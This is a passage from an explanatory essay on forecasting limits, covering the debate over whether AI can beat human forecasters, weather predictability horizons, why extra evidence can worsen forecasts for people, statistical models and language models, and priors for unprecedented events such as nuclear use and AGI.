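Whether human forecasters are already near the lowest achievable error has become part of a larger argument about AI. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that many tasks have a high "irreducible error" and that people already perform close to that limit. They name forecasting as one such task, and predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple tools, on geopolitical events such as elections. The prediction requires both that the irreducible error is high and that people are already near it, and these two claims need separate evidence.

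The blogger Scott Alexander called the prediction a great test case in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026). By then, AI forecasters were close to the level of the best human forecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor's view becomes more plausible if AI forecasters level off there and less plausible if they keep improving.

Daniel Reeves, who worked on the 2010 study, replied in AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* (2026). He thinks most questions people care about are roughly as hard as predicting next month's weather, so he expects AI to become only slightly better than people at forecasting. He limits this prediction to the next couple of years and allows that a superintelligence might be different. But he rejects the conclusion that AI will be a normal technology. He compares forecasting to Candy Land, a children's board game that involves no skill,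 and argues that an AI that cannot beat people at it may still surpass them at almost everything else.

Alexander answered in Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (2026), where he put the odds at about 70 to 30 that AI would go far beyond the best people. He made several arguments against generalizing from the 2010 results:

- The gain from the market was larger than 3% suggests. Knowing how good the two football teams were cut the error by 0.8 points, and moving to the market cut it by another 0.4, which is half as much again.
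- Sports leagues work to keep games unpredictable, because nobody would watch a game with a known result.
- The simple film model already knew whether a film was a small independent release or a blockbuster, which left the market much less to add.
- On Metaculus, a forecasting site with mostly geopolitical questions, professional forecasters beat a constant 50% by 0.13 Brier points. The football market beat it by only 0.04.

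The Metaculus comparison shows that geopolitics is more predictable than football, but it gives little indication of how much forecasters could still improve. A question such as whether the United States will bomb Canada next month adds a lot to the gap over a 50% forecast, because anyone can answer it with near certainty. A set with many such questions would give a large gap even if forecasters could not reduce their error any further.

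Alexander also tried to estimate the room for improvement directly. He used a scale based on Metaculus results, where GPT-4 scores 0, professional forecasters about 35 and perfect foresight about 100. He assumed that AI would improve on the best people by as much as some earlier advance had improved on its predecessor. For each case, he calculated the average probability the AI would give to events that do happen when the market price is 50%. The last column adds the implied improvement in the Brier score if the AI is calibrated.

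| Earlier advance | Top score | Average forecast | Brier gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple models to markets in the 2010 study | 56 | 54% | 0.02 |
| Professional forecasters to Samotsvety, a leading team | 65 | 56% | 0.03 |
| Human champions to modern chess programs | 85 | 62% | 0.06 |

(For a calibrated forecaster, the average forecast on events that happen exceeds 50% by twice the Brier gain.)

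A rise from 50% to 54% is an average over forecasts that go both up and down, so it understates how far individual forecasts move. A Brier gain of 0.02 means the AI would typically differ from the market by about 14 points. That difference would matter to many people deciding what to do, even though the outcome would remain very uncertain.

These estimates are analogies, and nothing in chess determines how predictable elections are. Alexander concedes that some of the figures were rough calculations done with AI help, and that his scale is compressed in a way that could distort the comparison. He also asked an AI system to repeat the 2010 study with recent sports bets. The system reported nearly the same small gains, which would support Reeves, but Alexander could not follow its reasoning and does not vouch for it.

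The low end of Alexander's range may be close to what Reeves means by "slightly superhuman." About 200 independent questions with market prices near 50% would be enough to detect a gain of 0.02, so scoring forecasts on them can settle this part of the dispute.

Alexander suggests that some questions are the opposite of sports. Someone who fully understood AI and economics might know almost everything relevant to whether AI will take most human jobs by 2050. The error nobody can remove from such a forecast could be small, even if every current forecaster's error is much larger. Neither a contest nor a comparison with a simple model can test this yet, because both require known outcomes.

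### How fast small errors grow

Weather forecasters can study the floor differently because they have equations for how the atmosphere changes. They can run a model twice from almost identical starting conditions and watch the two forecasts drift apart. If the gap doubles at regular intervals, the useful length of a forecast is

T = d × log₂(L/e),

where d is the doubling time, e is the error in the starting conditions, and L is the error at which the forecast becomes useless.

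Suppose errors double every day and the starting error is 1/1,024 of the size that makes a forecast useless. The forecast lasts ten days, because 1,024 is ten doublings. Measuring the starting conditions twice as accurately extends it to 11 days. Extending it to 20 days requires measurements 1,024 times as accurate as the original ones. If errors doubled every five days instead, each halving of the starting error would add five days.

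The usual estimate that daily weather is predictable for about two weeks goes back to a 1966 report that found errors doubled every five days in an early model of the atmosphere. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) recounts this history and cites later work which found that cutting today's starting errors tenfold would extend useful forecasts in the middle latitudes to only about 15 days.

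If errors double at a constant rate, longer forecasts need much more accurate measurements, but there is no final limit on their length. A limit arises from the butterfly effect in its strict sense, in which errors at small scales, such as individual storms, grow faster than errors in large weather systems. More accurate measurements then extend the forecast by less and less. If halving the initial error adds a day, the next halving half a day and the next a quarter, and so on, the total gain will never exceed two days.

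Vonich and Hakim tested the two-week limit with GraphCast, a machine-learning weather model. For each of 732 starting times in 2020, they ran a forecast from the standard reconstruction of the weather at that time. They then compared the forecast with the weather that followed, adjusted the starting conditions slightly to reduce the error, and repeated this many times. The average error at ten days fell by 86%, and every forecast improved by at least 77%. In a set of 61 forecasts adjusted over a longer period, useful skill lasted 27.5 days.

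Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because finding the right starting conditions required knowing the weather that followed. The experiment shows that this model can track the real atmosphere for about four weeks from the right starting conditions. It does not lower the minimum error for a forecaster who has only today's measurements.

Some of the adjustments must also have been compensating for GraphCast's own faults. When Vonich and Hakim gave the same starting conditions to another model, Pangu-Weather, the improvement peaked at 21% on day four, compared with 62% for GraphCast on that day.

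A follow-up, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), adjusted GraphCast itself instead of the starting conditions, which improved the forecasts about as much. Mixtures of the two corrections worked similarly well, so the improvement alone could not show which source of error the corrections had removed. The study then accepted a change to the starting conditions only if it improved the forecasts of both GraphCast and a second model, Pangu-Weather. The gap between the two models' average improvements shrank from 64% to 10%, while GraphCast improved about as much as before. A correction that helps two different models is more likely to be information about the atmosphere.

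Another difficulty is that machine-learning weather models lack the butterfly effect, because their training data leave out small, fast processes (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*). These models therefore cannot show how much processes such as small storms limit forecasts. Pangu-Weather has versions that step forward 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours at a time. With the 24-hour version, tiny errors grew slowly and forecasts stayed skillful for 9.3 days. With the one-hour version, tiny errors grew much faster and forecasts stayed skillful for only 2.0 days.

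Vonich and Hakim suggest that because their forecasts matched the real atmosphere, which contains small storms, those storms may affect large weather systems only weakly. That is possible, but they chose the starting conditions using the real outcome, so the match is weaker evidence than a match from a true forecast would be. It is still unclear whether the two-week limit is real.

Forecasters can sometimes get past a horizon by changing what they predict. Dong and Mengaldo (2026), in *S2S-JEPA*, argue that machine-learning weather models do poorly beyond two weeks largely because they learn to predict fine details that are no longer predictable. Their model, which forecasts only the slowly varying parts of the weather, performed about as well as the leading European physics-based system, and better on several measures five to six weeks ahead.

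### What a floor estimate is good for

Yan and Rahal (2025), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, object to calling an outcome unpredictable when the lowest possible error depends on the information available. Life outcomes that are hard to predict from a survey may be easy to predict from records that nobody has collected yet. The paper divides the remaining error into four parts: a wrong model, a badly measured outcome, missing or badly measured inputs, and true randomness. Only the error from randomness can never be removed, and nobody can measure it because nobody can tell when the other three parts are gone. Yan and Rahal worry that people who believe the limit on accuracy is low will stop looking for predictions that could prevent harm.

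Lundberg and colleagues would accept much of this, since they define irreducible error relative to a particular task and say that changing the task can reduce it. They disagree with Yan and Rahal mainly about the future, because they expect low accuracy to remain the norm for life outcomes predicted from long-running surveys, while Yan and Rahal think nobody is in a position to know how predictable such outcomes will become. This objection is a bigger problem for Narayanan and Kapoor, because their claim that people are near the limit requires knowing where the limit is. Their prediction about AI and elections can still be tested without knowing that.

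A practitioner can usually decide where to direct effort by estimating the lowest error achievable with the evidence now available, without knowing how much error would remain with all possible evidence. If different methods make similar predictions and miss the same cases, as in the Fragile Families Challenge, a new kind of evidence is more likely to help than another model. If a simple model is nearly as accurate as a complicated one, it may be good enough. Salganik and colleagues advise policymakers to check this before they adopt a complex system, and to ask whether the accuracy they can achieve is adequate for the decision.

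The estimate also indicates how far forecasts should be from the base rate. Suppose an event happens to 10% of families and the best R² anyone has achieved is 0.05. The outcome variance is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, and calibrated forecasts with that R² have a variance of 0.05 × 0.09 = 0.0045. Their standard deviation is about 0.07, so a typical forecast should be within about seven points of 10%. Anyone who gives many families a 60% chance either has evidence the other forecasters lacked or is overconfident.

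Such an estimate is easy to misuse as a label. Svetunkov (2026), in *Five assumptions behind "forecastability"*, points out that when companies sort thousands of products into forecastable and unforecastable ones, the result depends on the models, the available data, the quantity being forecast, the horizon and the error measure. He would rather ask why a product is hard to forecast. Its sales may be truly random, the model may be wrong, or the forecaster may not know when the promotions are, in which case the remedy is to get the promotion calendar.

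## Why extra evidence can make a forecast worse

People, statistical models and language models have all produced worse forecasts, or no better ones, after receiving more evidence. Yet in 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that a rational person never expects to do worse by looking at free evidence before making a decision, and expects to do better if the evidence might change the decision. By this result, a forecaster who can get the promotion calendar for free should get it. Good's proof is sound, so at least one of its conditions must not hold in the cases where more evidence didn't help.

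### Why free evidence should never hurt

In *Rational Aversion to Information*, Neth illustrates the theorem with a race between two horses. A bettor thinks A and B are equally likely to win. A bet on either horse wins $1 or loses $2, so it loses 50 cents on average and the bettor stays out. The bettor can then read a free, accurate weather report, and gives A a three-in-four chance of winning in rain and B the same chance in sunshine. After reading the report, the bettor backs the favored horse and expects to gain 25 cents.

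The general proof, as set out by Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, compares two sums. Let g(k, j) be the chance that the evidence turns out to be k, multiplied by the expected payoff from action j in that case. A person who acts now has to choose one action for every case, and can get at most

max over j of [the sum over k of g(k, j)].

A person who looks first can choose a different action for each k, and gets

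the sum over k of [max over j of g(k, j)].

The second amount is never smaller, because someone who looks can still take the same action every time. The two amounts are equal only if one action is best whatever the evidence is. In the race, the rainy cases add 12.5 cents to the value of backing A, and the sunny cases subtract 62.5 cents. Someone who backs A now must accept both, while someone who reads the report first can keep the 12.5 cents and switch to B when it is sunny.

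The same holds for probability forecasts, where the action is the stated probability and the payoff is the Brier score. The expected improvement in the score equals the variance of the updated probability, which was 0.04 for the central bank's minutes in the earlier example.

The proof relies on several conditions:

- The evidence is free. Reading time and fees can outweigh the benefit.
- Looking does not change the outcome or the available actions. Skyrms gives the example of an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry, and lights it to make sure that it is.
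- The forecaster is certain to update correctly and then choose the best action. Updating correctly means adopting the probability that the forecaster already assigned to the event on the supposition that this evidence would turn up.
- The forecaster has exact probabilities and maximizes expected payoff. Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, show that the theorem does not extend to people whose beliefs are imprecise, such as "somewhere between 20% and 40%".
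- The forecaster does not treat their own choice as evidence about the outcome.

The last condition fails in Newcomb's problem, a situation forecasters rarely face. A psychologist has put $1 million in a closed box only if her test predicted that the player would take just that box and leave a second box containing $1,000. Evidential decision theory rates an action by how good it would be to learn that one had taken it, so it recommends taking only the closed box. Skyrms points out that a follower of this theory would refuse a free look inside, because after looking they would take both boxes whatever they saw, and taking both is a sign that the closed box is empty.

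The condition about updating matters far more in practice. Skyrms shows that the theorem still holds for vague evidence, such as a glimpse or a sudden insight, as long as forecasters trust their future selves. This means their forecast now, supposing they will later say 80%, should also be 80%.

Neth argues that people are often not justified in trusting themselves to respond correctly to new evidence. In one example, Ann will bet on the second flip of a coin whose bias she does not know. She can first see the result of the first flip, which should make her two-thirds confident that the second will match it. Her best choice is then a small bet worth 33 cents on average. But she might overreact and become more than 90% confident, in which case she would take a bet that wins $2 or loses $10. At the correct odds, that bet loses $2 on average. If Ann thinks the chance of overreacting is greater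 than one in seven, she should decline to see the first flip. Neth uses the same reasoning to explain why teachers grade papers without seeing the students' names.

The theorem also covers only what the forecaster expects, based on their own probabilities. These include how likely they think each piece of evidence would be if the event were going to happen and if it were not. A forecaster who gets these likelihoods wrong will still expect to gain from reading the evidence, but may make a worse forecast after reading it.

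### Counting one source three times

News reports often share a source, and a forecaster who treats them as independent will overreact. Suppose an event has a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9. Three articles each report a sign that the event is coming, and each report is three times as likely to appear if the event is coming as if it is not. A forecaster who treats the reports as independent multiplies the odds by 3 for each one, which gives 27 to 9, or 75%.

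If all three articles rest on one anonymous official, the forecaster should multiply the odds by 3 only once, which gives odds of 3 to 9 and a forecast of 25%. The second and third newspapers would have repeated the official's statement whether or not it was true, so their articles add no evidence.

This mistake worsens the forecast more than the news improves it. Stating 75% when the evidence supports 25% adds 0.25 to the expected Brier score, while a forecaster who never saw the news and stayed at 10% would add only 0.02.

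Real cases often lie between these extremes. If the second and third reporters each made a few calls of their own, their articles might each multiply the odds by 1.5 once the first is known, and the forecast would be 43%. The weight of each new article depends on how much more likely it is to appear if the event is coming than if it isn't, given the articles already in hand.

Newspaper coverage creates a similar problem, because papers write many articles about a bank that might fail and none about one that is plainly sound. A forecaster who treats each article as a sign of failure, without considering how much coverage any rumor of trouble attracts, will give failure a higher probability the more they read.

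### More data for a wrong model

More evidence can also mislead a forecaster who considers only wrong explanations of the outcome. Beliefs can be expected to settle on the truth as data accumulate only if the truth is among the possibilities under consideration. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that otherwise beliefs end up confined to a set of wrong answers. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, found that beliefs concentrate on the candidates closest to the truth, by a standard measure of the distance between probability distributions, so the forecaster becomes confident in an answer that is still wrong.

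For example, suppose an event happens in 60% of cases, and a forecaster considers only two possible rates, 50% and 80%. If the event happens in 60 of the first 100 cases, the data favor 50% by about 4,700 to 1. The forecaster is now almost certain of a figure that is ten points too low, and another thousand cases will only increase that certainty.

Berk gave an example in which beliefs never converge, and a fair coin shows how this can happen. Suppose the forecaster believes that the coin lands heads either 40% or 60% of the time. Both answers are equally wrong, so luck decides which one the data favor. After 100 flips, the numbers of heads and tails typically differ by about 10, which favors one answer by about 58 to 1. After 10,000 flips, they typically differ by about 100, and the odds are about 4 × 10^17 to 1. If the forecaster keeps flipping, the data will eventually favor the other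 answer, and the forecaster will become just as sure of that one.

The forecaster did the arithmetic correctly in both examples, so checking the updating would not reveal the error. The warning sign is that the data would be very surprising under every possibility the forecaster considered. If a fair coin lands heads 5,050 times in 10,000 flips, the result is far from the 4,000 or so expected from a 40% coin and the 6,000 or so expected from a 60% coin. A forecaster who only compares those two possibilities with each other will not notice that neither fits.

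### Shared data without agreement

Two competent people can also see the same evidence indefinitely and still disagree, because they interpret it differently. *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2016) discusses inspectors looking for a covert nuclear weapons program. Radioactive residue at one site is evidence of a program, and residue at three sites is close to proof. Past some point, though, more detections are evidence about whether the readings are reliable. If the inspectors find residue everywhere in the country, they will start to suspect that the instruments are wrong or are responding to the local geology.

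Suppose two analysts both start at 50% that there is a program, and the inspectors find residue at 90% of sites, far more than either analyst expected with or without a program. The first thinks this result is five times as likely if there is a program. The second thinks it is five times as likely if there is none, since a government with a program to hide would not leave traces everywhere. The first now says 83% and the second 17%. Ten thousand more inspections with the same 90% rate would not change either figure, because the analysts already agree about the rate.

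The usual theory assumes that people know exactly how often each signal appears in each state of the world. Acemoglu and his coauthors prove that if two people have even slight doubts about these rates, each can be almost certain of eventually learning the truth and also almost certain that the two of them will never agree. Whether this disagreement persists as the doubts shrink depends on how quickly the probability falls for signal rates further from the expected one. If it falls slowly, as in the distributions that economists often use for incomes, disagreement can last however small the doubts become. If it falls quickly, as in a normal distribution, the disagreement shrinks with the doubts.

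In their model, early agreement can also be temporary. When the two people's doubts are small, early evidence brings their beliefs together, and they may stay close for a long time. Their beliefs can move apart later, once there is enough data for small differences in interpretation to matter.

This is mathematically possible, but the paper does not measure how many real disagreements it causes. The possibility undermines the common assumption that two experts who still disagree must have read different things, which matters for long-running disputes such as the one about AI risk.

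### Experiments on people

In 1965 Stuart Oskamp tested how receiving more information about a case affects people's judgments of it. He gave a case study of a man he called Joseph Kidd to eight clinical psychologists, 18 psychology graduate students and six undergraduates. The case study came in four parts, covering Kidd's present work, his childhood, his school and college years, and his army service and later life. After each part, the participants answered the same multiple-choice questions about Kidd's behavior and attitudes and stated how confident they were.

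Participants would have got 20% of the answers right by guessing. They got 26% right after the first part and 28% after the fourth, while their average confidence rose from 33% to 53%. If their stated confidence is treated as a probability forecast, the penalty for overconfidence, calculated from these averages, grew from about 0.005 to about 0.06. The forecasts therefore became much worse even though the answers were no less accurate.

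All the questions concerned one man, so the flat accuracy might be specific to his case. Paul Slovic's study of horse-race handicappers was more varied. According to *Additional information*, Slovic showed the handicappers a list of 88 variables about horses and races and asked which 5, 10, 20 or 40 they wanted. They then predicted the top finishers in a series of races with each amount of information.

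Over 40 races, eight handicappers had the same average accuracy at picking the winner however much information they had. With more information, three became less accurate, two became more accurate and three did not change, but all eight became steadily more confident. The Center for the Study of Intelligence, the CIA's research center, published an account of the results as a lesson for intelligence analysts.

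The handicappers chose the variables themselves, so the first five were presumably the most useful, which makes it less surprising that the next 35 added little. Eight people are also too few to show how common the pattern is. But the two studies agree that further detail gave people more reasons for the answer they already favored, and that they mistook this for better evidence.

### Experiments on statistical models

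Statistical models can also do worse with more inputs, because each added variable requires another estimate from the same data, as in the Fragile Families Challenge.

*Simple versus complex forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2015) reviewed 32 papers containing 97 comparisons of simple and complex forecasting methods. The balance of evidence did not favor complexity in any of the papers. In the 25 papers that reported figures, the complex methods had 27% more error on average.

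The two researchers call a method "simple" if the people who use the forecast can understand how it works, and they say this has nothing to do with the number of variables. Their review is therefore direct evidence against methods that nobody can check, but only indirect evidence against adding information. Armstrong and a colleague once interviewed analysts at a large firm that had paid a high price for a model of how advertising affected its market share. None of the analysts could explain how the model worked, even though the vendor had provided courses on it.

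Google Flu Trends used the volume of many search queries to estimate the share of doctor visits that were for flu-like illness. Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues (2022) compared it with a rule that used only the latest official figure and assumed this week's share would equal it. The rule's average error was about half as large. The relationship between searches and illness kept changing, for example when news coverage led healthy people to search for symptoms, while the latest official figure was never far out of date. But such a rule is always late at turning points, so it would be a poor way to predict when an epidemic will peak.

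The best counter-evidence comes from the M competitions, in which the forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis and his colleagues ask teams to forecast thousands of real data series. In the third competition, published in 2000, complex methods generally did no better than simple ones. In the fourth, in 2018, a combination of a neural network and a classical smoothing method won, beating the average of several simple methods' forecasts by nearly 10%. But no entry that used only machine learning beat that average.

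In the fifth competition, in 2020, teams forecast the daily sales of Walmart products. The leading teams used machine learning on many related products at once, along with price and calendar data. The winner's error was more than 20% below that of the best simple benchmark, but fewer than one team in ten beat that benchmark.

Extra inputs improved forecasts when a model could learn how a price cut or a holiday affects sales from tens of thousands of related series. The simple rule was safer when there was only one short series and the relationship between input and outcome kept shifting, as with flu searches. Even with abundant data, most teams that tried complex methods would have done better with the benchmark.

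### Experiments on language models

Language models can read more than any handicapper, but whether the reading helps depends on the model, the topic and the articles.

*The Corroboration Illusion* (Lu and Zhang, 2026) tested small open models on 500 resolved questions from prediction sites. For each question, the system searched 17.4 million news articles, kept those the model rated most relevant, summarized them and took the median of five forecasts. It could use only articles collected before the forecast date. In the table, ranking is the chance that the model gives a higher probability to an event that happened than to one that did not.

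| Forecaster | Articles | Average forecast | Brier score | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen (7 billion parameters) | No | 0.33 | 0.159 | 0.71 |
| Qwen | Yes | 0.49 | 0.250 | 0.72 |
| Qwen, told to stress base rates and given fewer articles | Yes | 0.39 | 0.184 | 0.74 |
| Hermes (8 billion parameters) | No | 0.42 | 0.192 | 0.72 |
| Hermes | Yes | 0.48 | 0.226 | 0.75 |

The articles made the Brier scores worse but the ranking of events slightly better, so they did contain information. The scores worsened mainly because the articles pushed the forecasts upward. Only 15% of the events happened, and the articles raised Qwen's average forecast from 33% to 49%. This increased the squared gap between the average forecast and 15% by 0.083, nearly all of the 0.091 increase in its Brier score. For Hermes, the same calculation accounts for the entire increase.

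The lean grew with the amount of reading. Qwen's average forecast was 20% on questions for which it found no relevant articles and 46% when it had three to five. Some of this could be legitimate, since likely events may get more coverage, but the average was far too high overall. Someone who said 15% every time would have scored 0.127, better than any of the models, and the market prices scored 0.074. (Lu and Zhang mainly study manipulation, and found that planted false articles moved the forecasts by the same amount whichever publisher's name they carried.)

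Khandoga and colleagues found in their study of Ukraine markets that one-sided coverage can also mislead larger models. When English-language material moved a forecast toward Russian capture of a town, the move was in the wrong direction 64% to 72% of the time. Moves toward capture were wrong just as often for a model whose training data extended past the outcomes. They concluded that the problem lay mainly in the articles.

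The models' written reasoning supports this explanation. It contains 77 descriptions of Russia "advancing into" territory and none of Ukraine doing so, and 60 discussions of what would happen "if Russia succeeds" but none of the reverse. The collection of more than 16,000 articles was 89% Western media and had no Ukrainian-language analysis. A chart of past prices helped the models more than all the English material combined.

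The study's error rate may overstate the harm from the English material. Only three of the 65 territorial markets ended in a capture, so the researchers judged each move against the market price up to a week later. With so few captures, most prices must eventually have fallen toward zero, so any upward move would probably have been wrong more than half the time, whatever the model had read. The English material also reduced accuracy only on questions about territory, not on negotiations, sanctions and similar topics.

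Coverage differs by topic in other ways too. In *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, Karkar and Chopra (2026) gave four models 150 questions from prediction sites, 25 in each of six categories. The models answered each question once without news and once with up to ten news snippets published before the question was posted. The table shows the percentage of correct yes-or-no answers, both as an average over the four models and for GPT-5, the newest.

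| Category | All four, no news | All four, news | GPT-5, no news | GPT-5, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 47 | 59 | 56 | 60 |
| Sports | 52 | 59 | 52 | 56 |
| Politics | 67 | 68 | 64 | 72 |
| Geopolitics | 85 | 80 | 84 | 84 |
| Technology | 68 | 58 | 68 | 68 |
| Entertainment | 63 | 49 | 52 | 56 |

Across all categories, news lowered average accuracy from 64% to 62%, so the gains and losses nearly canceled out. GPT-5 did not get worse in any category, while the other three models all did worse overall. Each category had only 25 questions, so one answer changes a score by four percentage points, and the individual differences could easily be luck. Still, the model that used news best was also the newest, which suggests that newer models may use news better.

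(The study's Brier scores are harder to interpret. GPT-4.1 answered 88% of the geopolitics questions correctly without news but scored 0.40, worse than saying 50% every time. The scoring treats the stated confidence as the chance of "yes", and in some of the examples a model gave a high confidence to "no".)

Karkar and Chopra read the models' reasoning and identified three common mistakes:

- Models gave recent news too much weight. Asked whether the S&P 500 would be above 6,050 on June 13, one model went from 34% to 54% after reading about record highs, and the index fell short. One such miss proves little, since 54% is close to a coin flip.
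- They treated rumors as facts. One model was 85% sure that US tariffs on China would not exceed 150% by the end of June. After reading headlines saying that such an increase was "likely", it gave a 65% chance that they would.
- They lost track of the question. One question asked whether applications to MATS, an academic program, would open in March. The search results were mostly about the Mid-America Trucking Show, which has the same initials, and the model switched to answering about that.

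A fourth problem is that models do not adjust their forecasts by the right amount. Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025), in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, paired Metaculus questions with 1,613 news items that had appeared while people were forecasting. They compared how far each model's forecast moved after it saw the news with how far the human crowd's forecast moved, and found that the models generally adjusted too little.

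Showing the models every news item in order, instead of only the latest, did not fix this. Two of the three models moved in the same direction as the crowd less often, with rates falling from about 35% to 32% and from 34% to 30%. The larger models made more upward adjustments on questions where the crowd had not moved. These were very small models, with at most eight billion parameters, and the crowd can be wrong too. But the result resembles the upward lean in Lu and Zhang's test, and it was found without using the questions' outcomes.

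In contrast to these results, extra information helped on average in Prophet Arena, a benchmark that uses live questions from the prediction market Kalshi. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025) gave a range of models news sources, market data, both or neither for 100 of its events. The average Brier score was best with both and worst with neither. The news sources helped more in politics than in sports or entertainment, and in some individual cases they made the forecast worse.

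Market data alone did almost as well as market data plus news, probably because traders had already read the news. Adding news mainly made the results less variable. The models also tended not to give probabilities close to 100%, even when the market was nearly certain.

Yang and colleagues also had a language model grade the reasoning behind each forecast on a five-point scale, and checked a sample of the grades against human ratings. GPT-5 and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash got identical grades for extracting evidence from the sources, but GPT-5 scored almost a point higher for combining the evidence into a conclusion.

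The clearest losses came from small models that found relevant articles but weighed them badly, and from coverage that leaned one way. More capable models with good search usually gained, including the AIA team's and all eight models tested on the Bank of Korea question. But a stronger model can still be misled when every source shares the same slant. In the Ukraine study, Gemini 2.5 Pro took on more of the slant in the English material than Gemini 2.5 Flash, which has the same training data but reasons less.

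### How to add evidence safely

The first step is to record a forecast before reading anything, which makes it possible to calculate how much weight the new evidence received. The model that went from 15% to 65% on the tariff question multiplied the odds by more than ten. That would be justified only if headlines calling an increase "likely" were ten times as common when a threatened increase happened as when it didn't. A forecaster who calculates this ratio is likely to notice that trade disputes produce such headlines whether or not tariffs rise.

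Forecasters also benefit from writing down, before they read, what forecast each likely finding would justify. These forecasts, weighted by the chance of each finding, must average to the current one. If every article the forecaster can imagine would raise the probability, either the current forecast is too low or the forecaster is about to overreact.

The next step is to trace the reports to their origins and count the origins instead of the articles. Ten stories that all cite the same official, leaked document or poll should move the odds about as much as one story. If the origin is unclear, the forecaster can ask whether the first article would have been enough to prompt the second.

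An AI forecaster can limit the effect of repetition by making a separate forecast from each article, plus one from no articles, and taking the median. In Lu and Zhang's test, this improved the Qwen model's Brier score from 0.250 to 0.222 because the upward bias no longer grew with the number of articles. That was still worse than the 0.159 the model scored with no articles.

Once the forecaster has removed the repeats, the most useful addition is a source likely to make different errors. Another article from the same press pack will probably make the same ones. In the Ukraine study, adding Ukrainian military sources reduced the lean in all three models tested with them. Accuracy improved on average, but not for every model or by enough to rule out chance. The same sources made forecasts about diplomacy worse, so a source has to be relevant to the question as well as different.

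Sometimes the missing perspective is cultural. Khandoga and colleagues describe a market on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would wear a suit to the pope's funeral. Every model without access to the outcome confidently predicted that he would. That was a sensible inference about funerals, but it didn't account for how consistently he had avoided suits since the invasion.

The last step, once the questions resolve, is to score the forecasts made before and after reading. It makes sense to score each topic separately, since the same news search might improve forecasts about finance and worsen those about entertainment. Small effects take hundreds of questions to detect, so the forecaster should also look for warning signs that appear sooner, such as an average forecast that rises with the number of articles, or confidence that grows while accuracy stays the same.

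The comparison should include a baseline forecast made without reading any evidence, such as the base rate for an event or the last known value for a quantity like flu cases. If the forecast made after reading is no more accurate, the forecaster should use the baseline until they find out which step went wrong. Where the updated forecasts rank events better but are too high overall, as Qwen's were, recalibration can correct the upward bias while keeping the better ranking.

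## Forecasting events that have never happened

An event that has never happened has a historical base rate of zero, which is rarely a sensible forecast, since everything that has happened had a first time. The forecaster has to start from a prior, a judgment of how likely the event was before there was any record, and adjust it for the time that has passed without the event. The adjustment is often small, so the forecast depends mostly on the prior.

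### What a quiet record shows

The best-known method is the rule of succession, which the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace applied to the question of whether the sun will rise tomorrow. It assumes that every trial has the same unknown chance of success and that, before the first trial, all values of that chance from 0 to 1 are equally likely. After s successes in n trials, the chance of success on the next trial is

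(s + 1)/(n + 2).

This is the share of successes after adding two imaginary trials to the record, one success and one failure.

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war in the 81 years since 1945. If each year counts as a trial, the chance of such use in the next year is 1/83, or about 1.2%. After n years without such use, the chance of m more is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). For the next ten years that is 82/92, which leaves an 11% chance of use within the decade.

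The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, gives more weight to chances close to 0 or 1. It amounts to adding half a success and half a failure to the record, so the estimated chance for next year is 0.5/82, or about 0.6%. Statisticians use both priors to express ignorance, but the two estimates differ by a factor of two.

Waiting does little to settle which estimate is right. After ten more quiet years, Laplace's rule would give 1/93, or about 1.1%, and the Jeffreys prior about 0.5%. The first figure would stay about twice the second no matter how many quiet years followed. A quiet year is weak evidence because it is likely whether the risk is high or low. If the true chance were 2% a year, 81 quiet years in a row would still occur about one time in five. Ten more quiet years would favor a chance of 0.1% a year over 1.2% by only about 1.1 to 1.

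The research organization Rethink Priorities combined the historical record with the views of experts and forecasters, and put the chance of nuclear war at about 1.1% a year and the chance of one between the United States and Russia at 0.38%. The first estimate is close to the one from Laplace's rule, but both use the historical record, so their agreement is not an independent check.

### Which cases to count

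The calculation above starts just after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. A forecaster who includes 1945 counts one year of nuclear use in 82 and gets 2/84, or 2.4%. Another might count only the years in which two nuclear-armed countries were in a crisis, and get a much higher figure for a crisis year and a lower one for a calm year.

The reference class problem is that people can classify the same event in various ways, and its probability can change with the classification. Philosophers usually treat this as a flaw in frequentism, which defines a probability as a frequency within some class. In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Hájek argues that the rival interpretations have their own versions of the problem, including subjectivism, which treats a probability as a person's degree of belief. Someone who reports a degree of belief still has to decide which past cases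 should shape it.

The reference class problem is less serious for someone who makes many predictions at once. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that statistical tools can keep it small in this setting, although they cannot solve it for an individual case. An insurer with thousands of drivers, for example, can check its predictions against outcomes by age, city and type of car. A forecast of an unprecedented event concerns an individual case, and there are no past outcomes to check it against.

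### The same method applied to AI

Davidson's *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021) used Laplace's rule of succession to forecast artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as software that can perform virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. The field of AI dates from 1956, so by 2020 it had gone 64 years without AGI. The rule then gave a 20% chance of AGI by the end of 2036.

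Davidson rejected this figure because the prior behind it is unrealistic, given how long ambitious research projects take. The rule implies that researchers in 1956 had a 50% chance of success in their first year and a 91% chance within ten. If a trial is a month instead of a year, the ten-year chance becomes 99%.

The remedy was to replace the 50% with a judgment about how hard such projects usually are. In the simplest version of the method, if the first trial has a 1/N chance of success, the chance after n failures is 1/(N + n). With the same correction, a forecaster who in 1945 put the yearly chance of nuclear use at 1/100 would now put it at 1/181, or about 0.6%.

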